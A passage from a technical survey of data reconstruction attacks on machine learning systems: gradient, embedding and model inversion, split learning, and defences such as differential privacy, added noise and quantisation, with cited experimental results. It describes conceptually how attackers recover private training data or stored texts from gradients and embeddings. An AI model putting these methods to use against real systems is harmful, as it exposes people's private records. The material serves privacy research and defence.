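Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested this on networks trained on 1,000 to 20,000 photographs of celebrities. They had each attack generate as many pictures as there were training photographs and matched each picture to the most similar photograph in the same class. They defined coverage as the share of training photographs with at least one match.

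With 20,000 training photographs, Zhang, Jia and colleagues' attack produced realistic faces, but the faces' average PSNR was only 10.7 decibels even against the most similar photograph. Pure noise scored 10.0 decibels in Yin and colleagues' test, which used different images. The attack's coverage of the training set fell from 100% with 1,000 photographs to 32% with 20,000. Two other attacks matched photographs more closely, at about 14 decibels, but covered only 8% of the training set. Wen and colleagues conclude that the attacks mostly capture general information about the training data.

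Coverage is a poor measure by itself because it counts chance matches, such as noise that happens to be slightly more similar to one photograph than to another. By one measure of similarity, the 2015 method covered 55% of the 20,000 photographs with images that hardly resembled any of them.

Model inversion can still expose individuals when the model doesn't blend their records thoroughly. In their 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked decision trees, which classify people through a series of questions. BigML, which hosted such models, published the number of training records that followed each path through the tree. With these counts, the attack could infer whether a survey respondent had given a sensitive answer, for example about cheating on a partner. It produced no false positives for people in the training data, but it was much less reliable for everyone else.

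The parameters of some neural networks also encode individual training examples. Wen and colleagues cite a theorem by Haim and colleagues about certain two-class ReLU classifiers. Under idealised training, their final parameters are a weighted sum of the derivatives of the network's output at the individual training examples. An attacker can therefore search for a set of examples that reproduces the parameters, much as in gradient inversion but with the entire training set as the batch. In practice, none of the ten attacks Wen and colleagues tested, including this one, reconstructed a dataset exactly.

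### The three attacks side by side

| | Gradient inversion | Embedding inversion | Model inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker observes | A client's gradient or update | The vector of one text or image | A trained model or its outputs |
| Records mixed together | One batch, or all the batches in a client's local training | One | The whole training set |
| Access | The model's parameters | Usually queries to the embedder; otherwise leaked pairs or a large set of vectors | The model's parameters, or queries that return confidences or labels |
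| Objective | An input with the same gradient | An input with the same embedding | An input that the model assigns to a chosen class, or an attribute that explains a known output |
| Prior | None for exact attacks; otherwise smoothness, an image generator or a language model | Usually a language model for text; an image generator for faces | Population frequencies or an image generator |
| What the attack recovers | Individual examples, exactly or approximately | One input, from its topic to its exact wording | A typical member of a class, or a likely attribute of a known person |
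| Can the attacker check the answer? | Usually, by computing the gradient again | Yes, with queries to the embedder | Only whether the model accepts it |

The number of records mixed together explains much of the difference in results and also affects whether the attacker can check a reconstruction. An attacker with a gradient or an embedding can run a guess through the same computation and compare the result with the one they have. In gradient inversion, a match can still be misleading, as with the jumbled images that had almost the same gradients as the originals.

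For text embeddings, a close match is stronger evidence that the original text has been recovered. Very few of the reconstructions by Morris and colleagues combined a high cosine similarity between embeddings with a low BLEU score, which measures word overlap with the original text. They note, however, that researchers have deliberately constructed unrelated texts with similar embeddings.

In model inversion, the attacker can only check how confidently the model classifies the result. Wen and colleagues used the 2015 method to make images that looked like random noise but were still classified with confidence above 0.9. Even a realistic face classified with high confidence could be a new picture that merely has the right features.

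### What the number of bits can and can't prove

An embedding of 768 numbers has 24,576 bits, while a 32-token text needs at most about 480 (32 × log₂ 32,000, for a vocabulary of 32,000). Real text needs fewer, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish. Even a text of random tokens would have to be about 1,640 tokens long to need every bit in the vector.

A gradient can hold much more information because it contains one number per parameter. For McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition network, the gradient is about 53 million bits, roughly 8,500 times the size of a digit image.

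These counts show that an embedding or gradient is large enough to hold the input, but the computation that produces it may still discard some or all of that input. An embedder that averaged a fixed vector for each word would give "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" the same embedding, no matter how many numbers the embedding contained. Similarly, if a classifier already gives the correct label a probability of 1, its error can't fall any further, so every number in the gradient is zero whatever the input was.

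Information can also be present but impractical to recover. An encrypted message has at least as many bits as the original, yet an attacker without the key can't read it. So the evidence that embeddings and gradients are invertible has to come from successful attacks such as vec2text.

Counting bits is more conclusive when a model has too few to store the data. Fredrikson and colleagues trained the warfarin model on 2,644 patients, each with one of 18 combinations of the two genes. Storing an arbitrary list of these combinations takes about 11,000 bits, while a linear model with 20 coefficients of 32 bits has 640. Such a model can't store every patient's combination, which supports the conclusion that the attack relied mainly on a general relationship.

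### Do gradient attacks work on embeddings?

Morris and colleagues call their work "analogous" to research on gradient leakage, because in both cases people share gradients or embeddings instead of the underlying data. But they say that gradient techniques don't apply to embeddings, since a gradient is "relatively high-resolution" and an embedding is only a single vector.

The exact gradient inversion attacks rely on information that a single embedding doesn't contain. DAGER, for example, tests tokens against a subspace defined by the many columns of a gradient matrix, but a single embedding defines only a line. Another exact method divides a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient, which has no equivalent for an embedding.

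Searching for an input that produces the right numbers is a more general idea. Song and Raghunathan had already tried it on embeddings in 2020. Their method, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, replaces each token with an adjustable mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so the attacker can change the text gradually and use the embedder's derivatives. A temperature setting controls how close each mixture is to a single token. The method's near-total failure on BERT supports Morris and colleagues' claim.

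Two later attacks, ZSinvert, which Morris helped develop, and Zero2Text, show that a different kind of search can work. They build a text one token at a time and test each extension against the embedding, much as DAGER tests its extensions against the gradients.

On GPT-style models, DAGER can confirm that the beginning of a text is correct before recovering the rest. ZSinvert can only rank beginnings, because an embedding represents the complete text and may be quite far from the embedding of a correct beginning. A wrong beginning may therefore rank higher than the right one, which helps explain why ZSinvert often recovers the topic and some facts but gets the wording wrong.

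So Morris and colleagues were right that an embedding gives a search less guidance, but wrong if they meant that searching can't work. The difference also comes partly from access to the model, since a server in federated learning has all the parameters, while Morris and colleagues' method had to work with commercial embedders that only answer queries.

For images, the search carries over more directly, because pixels and latent vectors can change gradually. DiffMI, a 2026 attack on face embeddings by Zhou and colleagues, adjusts the latent vector of a ready-made image generator until the generated face has an embedding similar to the stored one. The resulting face has the same identity but isn't necessarily the original photograph. Developers train face embedders to give similar vectors to different pictures of the same person, so an embedding may lose details such as lighting even though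 it comes from a single picture. The result resembles that of model inversion, but it comes from how the embedder was trained rather than from the mixing of records.

### Split learning, vertical learning and hidden features

In split learning, a client runs the first layers of a network on its data and sends the resulting vectors to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The server then sends gradients back so that the client can train its layers. Split inference divides a trained network in the same way, usually to reduce computation on the client's device. In both cases, the server receives effectively an embedding of each input, so it doesn't have to separate the inputs in a batch, as it would in gradient inversion. But the client may keep its layers secret, and in split learning those layers change throughout training.

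According to Zhou and colleagues, the first systematic study of such attacks, by He and colleagues, considered servers with different kinds of access. A server that has the client's layers can search for an input that produces the same vector. If it can only query the layers, it can train a decoder on pairs of inputs and vectors. If it can't query them either, it first has to build an imitation of them, much as TEIA imitates an unknown embedder.

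In the feature-space hijacking attack, which Zhou and colleagues also describe, a dishonest server sends back false gradients that train the client's layers to produce vectors like those of an encoder the server controls. The server has already trained a decoder for that encoder on public data, so it can decode the client's vectors too. This resembles an active server's attack in federated learning, and a client could likewise detect it.

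In UnSplit, by contrast, the attacker follows the protocol. The attacker needs to know only the architecture of the client's layers, and alternates between adjusting a guess of those layers' parameters and a guess of the input. Moving more layers to the client removes some detail from the vectors, but Zhou and colleagues warn that the protection depends on the architecture and the task.

The same problem arises when several organisations train one language model together, each running some of its layers and passing the hidden vectors, or activations, to the next. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack by Dai and colleagues that trains a decoder on public texts and their activations, then uses it to reconstruct another participant's private training text.

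Vertical federated learning is for organisations that hold different information about the same people, such as a bank and a hospital. In a common design, each organisation computes a vector for each person from its own columns and sends it to a coordinator, which combines the vectors to make a prediction. These vectors are also embeddings, and simple ones can be easy to invert. Suppose a hospital has two numbers about a patient, 40 and 3, and sends their sum and difference, 43 and 37. A coordinator that knows how the hospital computed the vector can solve for both numbers. If the hospital sends only the sum, many pairs fit, and the coordinator needs a prior to choose between them. The coordinator normally doesn't know how the other organisations compute their vectors, so it would first have to learn or imitate their computations, as in split learning.

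The second stage of some gradient attacks is an embedding attack. When a fully connected layer comes after convolutional layers, the exact attacks described earlier recover only the activations that enter it. The attacker must then invert these activations, which are an embedding of the image. In Dimitrov and colleagues' test on VGG-16, most of the loss occurred in this second stage.

An attack closer to model inversion is also possible in federated learning. In *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), a malicious participant trains an image generator, using the shared model to score its images, until it produces convincing examples of a class. The participant doesn't need another client's individual update. However, Melis and colleagues point out that this attack too produces pictures similar to the training data only if the class's members look alike. The pictures can be traced to a particular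 client only if that client holds all the training data for the class.

### Disagreement over names

Researchers disagree about which of these attacks count as model inversion. Zhou and colleagues include attacks on embeddings and split learning, so they list vec2text as model inversion. They exclude gradient inversion because it starts from a training gradient, and so place Zhu and colleagues' attack in a neighbouring field. They note that another survey of model inversion, by Yang and colleagues, does cover gradient reconstruction.

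Wen and colleagues use the broader term "data reconstruction" for both Zhu and colleagues' gradient attack and Fredrikson and colleagues' face attack. They classify attacks by whether the target is a fixed training set or data that changes the model during training, and by the attacker's access to the model and to similar data. None of their ten attacks is on stored embeddings.

Researchers also disagree about whether model inversion includes training data extraction, in which an attacker prompts a generative model to reproduce parts of its training data. Fang and colleagues count such attacks on image generators as model inversion. Zhou and colleagues treat them as a separate problem because the attacker samples from the model and doesn't invert an observed signal. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, list training data extraction separately from model inversion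 but put both in a larger group of attacks that use a model to learn about data. The group also includes membership inference, which only determines whether a particular record was in the training set.

Calling embedding inversion a kind of model inversion can mislead readers about whose data is at risk. Zhou and colleagues define model inversion as recovering training data or sensitive characteristics that the model represents, but they also include recovering any input the model has processed. A medical note in a vector database was probably never part of the embedder's training data, so preventing the embedder from memorising its training data would do nothing to protect the note.

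## Adding noise, and what differential privacy guarantees

Most of the attacks described so far work best on exact numbers, so a simple defence is to add random noise to a gradient or embedding before anyone else sees it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical definition of the privacy that such noise guarantees.

### The definition

Let M be a randomised procedure, such as training a model with added noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

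P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy guarantees that changing one record can't make any result much more likely. A smaller ε (the privacy budget) gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. To hide whether a record was in the data, *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) recommends an ε of about 1 and a δ of at most one divided by the number of records.

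Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record is in a dataset, and δ is 0. If ε is 1, seeing the output can change the odds by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so the attacker can become at most 73% sure. If ε is 8, the maximum factor is about 2,981, and the attacker could become up to 99.97% sure. These limits hold however much computing power the attacker has, even if the attacker already knows every other record.

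### Clipping, noise and averaging

The standard algorithm for training neural networks privately is DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

1. Include each training example in the batch with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a limit C, shorten it to length C without changing its direction. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
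4. Add up the clipped gradients. Then add random noise to every number in the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation Cσ, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and take an ordinary training step.

Without clipping, one unusual example could change the sum by any amount, so no fixed level of noise would be sure to hide it. After T steps, the privacy budget is roughly ε ≈ q√(T·log(1/δ))/σ. With q = 0.01, T = 10,000, δ = 0.00001 and σ = 1, ε is about 3.4. The guarantee covers the noisy sums from every step, and so the final model too.

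Clipping without noise is a weak defence. It leaves the direction of a single example's gradient unchanged, and Geiping and colleagues' attack compares only directions. Some clients clip each layer separately, which changes the overall direction, but *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker can estimate the clipping limit from the length of each layer's gradient.

Noise prevents gradient inversion only if the client adds it. When the server adds the noise, as in the main method for Google's keyboard, it still receives exact updates. When n clients each add full-strength noise, the noise in the total is √n times as large as if one party had added it once. Secure aggregation, covered in a later section, can reduce this extra noise by letting each client add only a share.

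### How noise limits reconstruction

Reconstructing a record takes far more information than deciding whether it was in the dataset, because the attacker has to pick it out from all plausible records. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) used this difference to derive a bound in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. Let κ be the highest probability of guessing the record closely enough without seeing the output. If δ is 0, seeing the output can raise this probability to at most κ·e^ε.

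Suppose a record is a list of yes-or-no answers, all combinations are equally likely, and ε is 8. With 10 answers, κ is 1/1,024 and the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. With 20 answers, the attacker's chance of success is at most 0.3%, and with 30 it is at most about 3 in a million. Each additional answer halves κ, so the protection holds as long as ε grows more slowly than the number of unknown values in the record.

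The bound depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. If they know Anna's whole medical record except for her diagnosis, which is one of ten possibilities, κ is 1/10 and an ε of 8 guarantees nothing. An ε that protects a photograph may therefore fail to protect a single sensitive fact.

Balle and colleagues tested an attacker who knows every training record except one. For linear and logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the missing record exactly. The gradients of all the records add up to zero at the best-fitting parameters, so the missing record's gradient is the sum of the known records' gradients with the sign reversed. If the model has an intercept, which acts like a neuron's bias, the attacker can then divide the missing record's weight gradient by its intercept gradient to get the record, as in the exact attacks on fully connected layers.

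To attack a neural network, the attacker trains many models, each on the known records plus a different substitute for the missing one. The attacker then trains another network to predict the substitute from a model's parameters. This attack reconstructed digits and CIFAR-10 photographs from ordinary models. It failed on models trained with DP-SGD, even when ε was far too large to hide whether a record was in the data.

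Hayes and colleagues also gave the attacker all the noisy gradient sums from training. The attacker subtracted the known records' clipped gradients from each sum and searched for an image whose clipped gradients matched the remainder. This worked much better than using only the final model, but good reconstructions began only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10.

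A failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. One earlier result showed that the mean squared error must be at least 1/(4(e^ε − 1)). At an ε of 10, this is about 0.00001, so the theory at the time didn't rule out near-perfect reconstructions, even though the attack recovered nothing useful at that ε.

The bound by Balle and colleagues is more informative. For T steps that each use the whole dataset, the probability of success is at most

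exp(−(√log(1/κ) − √(T/(2σ²)))²),

provided the first square root is larger than the second. Otherwise, the bound is 1. Suppose the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the record and σ is 10. After 100 steps, the chance of success is at most 0.012%. After 1,000 steps, the limit rises to 11%.

Hayes and colleagues derived a tighter bound on how often reconstruction can succeed and an attack whose success rate comes close to it, so neither can be improved much. Their attacker has a list of candidate records, one of which is correct. They also found that training runs with the same ε but different settings can differ considerably in how often reconstruction succeeds. A developer whose main concern is reconstruction should therefore calculate its probability directly instead of relying on ε.

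### How much noise stops gradient inversion

Bouros and Liavas tested their attacks on clipped gradients with added noise, using batches of 32 images and a clipping limit of 1. For a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, some images were still recognisable at a noise multiplier of 0.0046, but all the attacks gave poor results at 0.0082. For VGG-16, some images were recognisable at 0.0026.

These small multipliers add a lot of noise in total because every parameter receives it. The three-layer network has about 1.84 million parameters, so at a multiplier of 0.0046 the noise vector has a length of 0.0046 × √1,840,000, or about 6.2, the same as the sum of the 32 clipped gradients. For VGG-16, the noise was more than five times as long as the gradient. The attacks probably still worked because a gradient contains many more numbers than the batch has pixels, which lets the search average out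 some of the noise.

Such low multipliers offer almost no formal protection. For a single step with a multiplier of 0.0046, T/(2σ²) is about 23,600, so Balle and colleagues' bound falls below 1 only if the attacker does not know more than about 34,000 bits of the record. A CIFAR-10 image has only 24,576 bits, so the bound would guarantee nothing even if every pixel were random.

With a multiplier of 1, the noise would be over 200 times as strong and would very likely stop these attacks. But the noise vector would have a length of about 1,360, while the sum of 32 clipped gradients has a length of at most 32. Training on such noisy gradients would be difficult, which is why private training uses large batches. Bouros and Liavas added noise only to the gradients they attacked, so they did not measure its effect on training.

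### Single records and whole classes

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one record, but the model can still reveal what many records have in common. In the earlier example of 1,000 pneumonia patients, removing one patient's X-ray hardly changes the model, so training can be differentially private and still let an attacker produce a typical pneumonia X-ray.

Similarly, differential privacy could remove most of the small advantage that Fredrikson and colleagues' warfarin attack has on patients in the training data, but it wouldn't hide the general relationship between genes and dose, which makes the model useful to doctors.

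Face recognition is harder to protect because all the pictures in a class can be of one person. In the 2015 face attack, each person had seven pictures. If the guarantee covers one picture, hiding all seven means applying the inequality seven times, so the factor e^ε becomes e^(7ε). At an ε of 1, the factor rises from 2.7 to about 1,100. The developer could instead treat all of a person's pictures as one record. The model would then have to behave almost the same whether or not it was trained on that person, and a model that met this requirement strictly couldn't learn to recognise anyone.

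### Why averaging doesn't help a stored vector

Private training works because it needs only the average gradient. The noise added to the sum doesn't grow with the number of examples n, so the noise in the average shrinks as 1/n. With C and σ both equal to 1, the noise in each number of the average over 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of 0.0001. For a single example, that standard deviation is 1, while the whole clipped gradient has a length of at most 1.

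A vector database can't average its entries in this way, since a search has to find one particular document. The definition itself carries over easily if each text counts as a dataset with one record. This is local differential privacy, and with δ = 0 it requires that, for any two texts x and x′,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S].

At an ε of 1, a cake recipe must be at least 37% as likely as a note about a penicillin allergy to produce any given stored vector. An attacker who sees the vector therefore learns very little about the text, but a search for penicillin can't reliably find the note either.

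Training the embedder with DP-SGD doesn't solve the problem, because it protects only the embedder's own training texts.

### What noise does to a vector

Many embedders produce vectors of length 1. If such a vector has 768 numbers, each is typically about 0.036 in magnitude. Adding independent normal noise with standard deviation s to each number gives a noise vector of length about s√768. In so many dimensions, the noise is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so the cosine similarity between the noisy vector and the original is about 1/√(1 + 768s²). This is 0.9996 for s = 0.001, 0.96 for s = 0.01 and 0.34 for s = 0.1.

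Search can tolerate more noise than these figures suggest. A document's similarity score is affected only by the noise along the query's direction, which has a standard deviation of s regardless of the number of dimensions. At s = 0.01, the score typically changes by about 0.01, which affects the ranking only when scores are very close. At s = 0.1, the typical change is 0.1, but in a database of 100,000 documents, a few scores will rise by more than 0.4, which can put unrelated texts at the top of the results.

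### Testing noise on text embeddings

Morris and colleagues added noise to GTR-base embeddings of 32-token texts and ran vec2text for ten rounds. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which scores the ranking of the top ten results from 0 to 1, and averaged it over a range of search tasks.

| Noise per number | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Vec2text, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
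| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search lost 2% of its quality and vec2text lost 87% of its BLEU score. (The paper's text gives 0.1 as the level at which BLEU drops by only 10%, but its tables show that this happened at 0.001.) Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five datasets, with 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents from each, and also found that 0.01 gave the best balance. They note that the noise level needs careful tuning, which quantisation avoids.

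Morris and colleagues trained their decoder only on clean embeddings. When noise is added to the target embedding, even a correct guess has an embedding that doesn't match it, so the corrector may replace words that were right. They acknowledge that training on noisy embeddings might improve the attack.

ZSinvert doesn't need such training. It ranks candidate texts by their similarity to the target, much as a search engine does, so noise that doesn't disrupt search shouldn't disrupt the attack either. ZSinvert's developers, Zhang and colleagues, tested this on MS MARCO passages. The table gives token F1 scores after correction.

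| Embedder | No noise | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 59.5 | 60.2 | 30.3 |
| GTE | 52.9 | 49.6 | 30.0 |
| GTR | 54.4 | 53.8 | 32.2 |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 50.4 | 54.3 | 37.8 |

Noise of 0.01 made little difference, and the small gains are probably variation between runs. Noise of 0.1 lowered the scores considerably, but it also lowered search quality. Zhang and colleagues took the search-quality results from Morris and colleagues' test of GTR-base, so it is less certain how well the other three embedders tolerate noise.

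The two tests suggest that noise of 0.01 blocks the existing vec2text decoder, which can recover exact wording, but does not block an attack that recovers topics and many of the words.

Chen and colleagues compared their ALGEN attack with a different use of embeddings, classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the results for OpenAI's ada-002. With random vectors, the attack scored 12.4 on ROUGE-L and the classification was 40.5% accurate.

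| Noise per number | ALGEN, ROUGE-L | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.2 | 74.5% |
| 0.01 | 35.6 | 67.0% |
| 0.05 | 20.6 | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 18.7 | 44.0% |

Here, no noise level stopped the attack without also ruining the classifier. The accuracy figures are imprecise because the test set had only 200 examples. For T5 embeddings, accuracy even rose from 63% to 69% with noise of 0.01.

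An operator who adds noise should also avoid generating new noise each time they embed the same document. An attacker who collects k noisy copies of the embedding can average them, which reduces the noise by a factor of √k. With 100 copies, noise of 0.1 falls to 0.01, a level at which ZSinvert works almost as well as without noise.

### Local differential privacy for embeddings

Strict local differential privacy makes all texts hard to tell apart, so researchers usually apply a weaker version, metric local differential privacy, to embeddings. It replaces e^ε with e^(ε·dist(x, x′)), where dist is the distance between the two original vectors. This makes texts with similar embeddings hard to tell apart but can leave very different texts distinguishable.

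One way to achieve this is to add a noise vector whose probability density is proportional to e^(−ε × its length). In d dimensions, the noise has a typical length of about d/ε, so papers often report ε/d. If the original vector has length 1, an ε/d of 0.25 means the noise is about four times as long as the vector.

Kim and colleagues tested their Zero2Text attack against this kind of noise. The table shows their results for medical abstracts embedded with text-embedding-3-small, which produces 1,536 numbers. The noise per number and the cosine similarity follow from the formula.

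| ε/d | ε | Noise per number | Cosine with the original | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 0 | 1 | 35.4 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 0.006 | 0.97 | 34.0 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 0.013 | 0.89 | 34.3 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 1,536 | 0.026 | 0.71 | 32.5 | 16.0 |
| 0.5 | 768 | 0.051 | 0.45 | 27.4 | 11.7 |
| 0.25 | 384 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 20.4 | 7.0 |

The calculated cosines agree well with the experiment. Without noise, the reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the target embedding. Multiplying 0.69 by the cosines in the table gives predicted similarities of 0.67, 0.61, 0.49, 0.31 and 0.17 for the noisy targets. Kim and colleagues measured 0.66, 0.61, 0.48, 0.31 and 0.19. A second mechanism, which also satisfies the distance-based definition, gave almost the same BLEU scores.

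Kim and colleagues' conclusion that differential privacy fails to stop the attack fairly describes their results at an ε/d of 1 or more. At 0.25, BLEU-1 fell to about 20, and it probably can't fall much further, because any medical text shares some words with the original. In another test, where they disturbed the embedding with plain random noise, the attack still scored 15.6. Measured from that baseline, an ε/d of 0.25 removed about three-quarters of the attack's success.

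Kim and colleagues did not measure search quality, so it is unclear whether the noisy embeddings were still useful. An ε/d of 0.25 corresponds to noise of about 0.1 per number, which made search with GTR-base almost useless. An ε/d of 2 corresponds to noise close to the 0.01 that GTR-base tolerated well, but it barely affected the Zero2Text attack. The two embedders may respond differently to noise, so a proper test would measure search and inversion on the same noisy vectors.

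Even the strongest noise in the table provides almost no formal guarantee. If two texts have vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the vectors are about 0.45 apart. With an ε of 384, the definition allows some outputs to be e^172, or about 10^75, times as likely for one text as for the other. The protection is also weak in practice, because an attacker who has narrowed a note down to two candidates 0.45 apart could pick the right one about 99% of the time. Limiting the factor to e for these two texts would require an ε of about 2.2, which would make the noise almost 700 times as long as the vector.

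Chen and colleagues tested ALGEN at such small values of ε, from 1 to 12. For ada-002, ROUGE-L fell to between 10.9 and 13.1, about the same as for random vectors. They call the defence inadequate because the attack kept more than 25% of its original score, but random vectors also reach that level. Under the distance-based definition, noise added to a vector of 1,536 numbers at an ε of 12 would be about 128 times as long as the vector itself, so it isn't surprising that the attack recovered nothing.

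Surprisingly, though, Chen and colleagues report almost normal classification accuracy at an ε of 12. With this much noise, the cosine similarity between the noisy and original vectors would be less than 0.01, which should leave a classifier with almost no usable information. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the classifier received less noisy vectors than the attacker did, so they are weak evidence that local differential privacy can protect embeddings while keeping them useful.

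## Compression, learned concealment and secret transformations

Random noise tends to ruin search before it stops inversion, and it makes training on small batches difficult. Researchers have therefore tried defences that are meant to interfere less with search and training but have no formal guarantee. The evidence for them comes from experiments in which an attack works on unprotected data and fails on protected data. This evidence is weak if the attack ignores the defence, because a real attacker can be adaptive, which means knowing the defence and designing or training the attack against it.

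### Pruning and quantising gradients

Clients often compress their gradients to save bandwidth. Pruning keeps the entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Quantisation stores each entry with fewer bits. QSGD, a standard quantisation method, rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that keep the average correct. If the only permitted values are 0 and 1, a client with an entry of 0.6 sends 1 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. The average over many such clients is close to 0.6, but an attacker who sees one client's update gets only a 0 or a 1 for that entry.

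Du and colleagues tested both kinds of compression in a simulated system of 100 clients. The victim held only ten images and took a single training step, which favours the attacker. Quantising the gradients of an 18-layer ResNet to two bits protected CIFAR-100 images and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than 5%. Clipping the gradients had almost no effect on the attacks.

One of the attacks that Du and colleagues tested came from *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, in which Yue, Jin and colleagues (2023) concluded that compression is not a reliable defence. The attack searches for a smaller, encoded version of each image, which has fewer unknowns, and then restores the detail with a trained network. The table gives its LPIPS scores in that test. Lower scores are better for the attacker, and 0.1 is again the limit for a recognisable image. Swin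 is a type of vision transformer.

| Network and dataset | Quantisation | Pruning | Clipping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.229 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.165 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.190 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.186 |

Clipping barely affects the attacks, so the clipping column is a rough guide to how well this attack would do against an undefended client. On CIFAR-100, quantisation made the reconstructions much worse than clipping did, so it probably protected the images. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet, the attack did slightly better against quantisation than against clipping, so it seems to have failed there for some other reason, perhaps the batch size.

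Du and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the fact that Yue and colleagues did not test the defences in a practical federated system. But compression also leaves a lot of information in the gradient. The ResNet has roughly 11 million parameters, so at two bits per parameter its gradient is still about 90 times the size of ten CIFAR images combined, although this doesn't prove that anyone can recover the images from it.

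Pruning is an especially doubtful defence because some attackers deliberately discard part of the gradient. Fan and colleagues' FedLeak attack, for example, works better when it compares only half of the entries. An attacker who receives a pruned gradient can likewise compare only the remaining entries.

*Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general way to adapt. The attacker takes public data similar to the client's, computes the gradients, applies the client's defence to them, and trains a network to reconstruct the original data from the results. The network learns to handle the compression from these examples, so the attacker doesn't have to work out how to undo it. This is the same approach as training a decoder on embeddings, applied to gradients. Wu and colleagues used it to break defences based on compression and noise, for both images and text.

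### Rounding embeddings and model outputs

Vector databases often quantise embeddings to save storage. Seputis and colleagues tested whether this also protects the embedded text. Their simplest method scales each vector so that its largest entry becomes 127, rounds every entry to a whole number, and scales the vector back before use. Each stored entry takes 8 bits instead of 32. If the largest entry is 0.127, the scaling factor is 1,000, so an entry of 0.0364 is stored as 36 and restored as 0.036.

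They ran the existing vec2text decoder for GTR-base on five datasets. Search quality is again NDCG@10.

| Dataset | Search, original | Search, 8-bit | BLEU, original | BLEU, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281 | 0.281 | 59.1 | 19.0 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207 | 0.206 | 38.5 | 16.0 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.246 | 0.245 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Quora (questions) | 0.844 | 0.844 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
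| SciFact (science) | 0.261 | 0.256 | 56.6 | 24.2 |

A second method, which also adjusts for the smallest entry, gave almost the same results. Neither method has a setting to tune, which Seputis and colleagues consider an advantage over adding noise.

The drop in BLEU is surprisingly large, given that the rounding errors in the example above have a standard deviation of about 0.0003. In Morris and colleagues' test, random noise of 0.001, more than three times as strong, did much less damage. GTR-base's vectors may contain a few very large entries, which would make the rounding coarser for all the others, but Seputis and colleagues did not investigate this.

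They trained no decoders, and they acknowledge that an attacker might recover some of the loss by training one on quantised vectors. This would be easy because the attacker only has to round the training vectors first. The quantised vectors also still have 6,144 bits, far more than are needed to encode a 32-token passage.

Zhuang and colleagues ran the closest test, on product quantisation. This method cuts each vector into pieces and, for each piece, stores only the number of the closest entry in a codebook, a list of 256 typical values for that piece. With 768 pieces, vec2text's BLEU fell from 79.2 to 2.2 and its token F1 from 90.9 to 16.4. The share of questions with an answer among the top ten passages stayed at 75%.

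Zhuang and colleagues retrained vec2text for each embedder they compared, but don't say whether they also trained it on the quantised vectors. The result is hard to explain by lost precision. Their vectors have 768 numbers, so each piece is a single number, which the method rounds to one of 256 values. This is about as fine as the 8-bit rounding that left a BLEU of around 20. One possibility is that vec2text received the code numbers instead of the values they stand for. In that case the codebook would have worked like a secret key, but a thief who copies the database would probably get the codebook too.

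Two other experiments by Zhuang and colleagues show more clearly what retraining can achieve. In one, they trained an embedder that produces 256 numbers instead of 768, then trained vec2text to invert its vectors. The exact-match rate fell from 43.0% to 5.9% and the token F1 from 90.9 to 59.9, while search quality fell by about two percentage points. Shorter vectors made exact recovery rare even for a decoder trained on them, but it still recovered more than half of the words.

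The other experiment used random noise. A decoder trained on clean vectors had a BLEU score of 85.3 without noise and 12.7 with it. Training a decoder on noisy vectors raised the score with noise to 21.0, which recovered only about a tenth of the loss. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that noise remains effective against an attacker who trains for it. But the retrained decoder's token F1 was 55.3, so it still recovered many of the words. Retraining might help more against quantisation, since rounding always changes a given vector in the same way.

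An attacker may not even need to retrain, because rounding that doesn't degrade search should, like weak noise, have little effect on ZSinvert. Neither Seputis and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues tested this.

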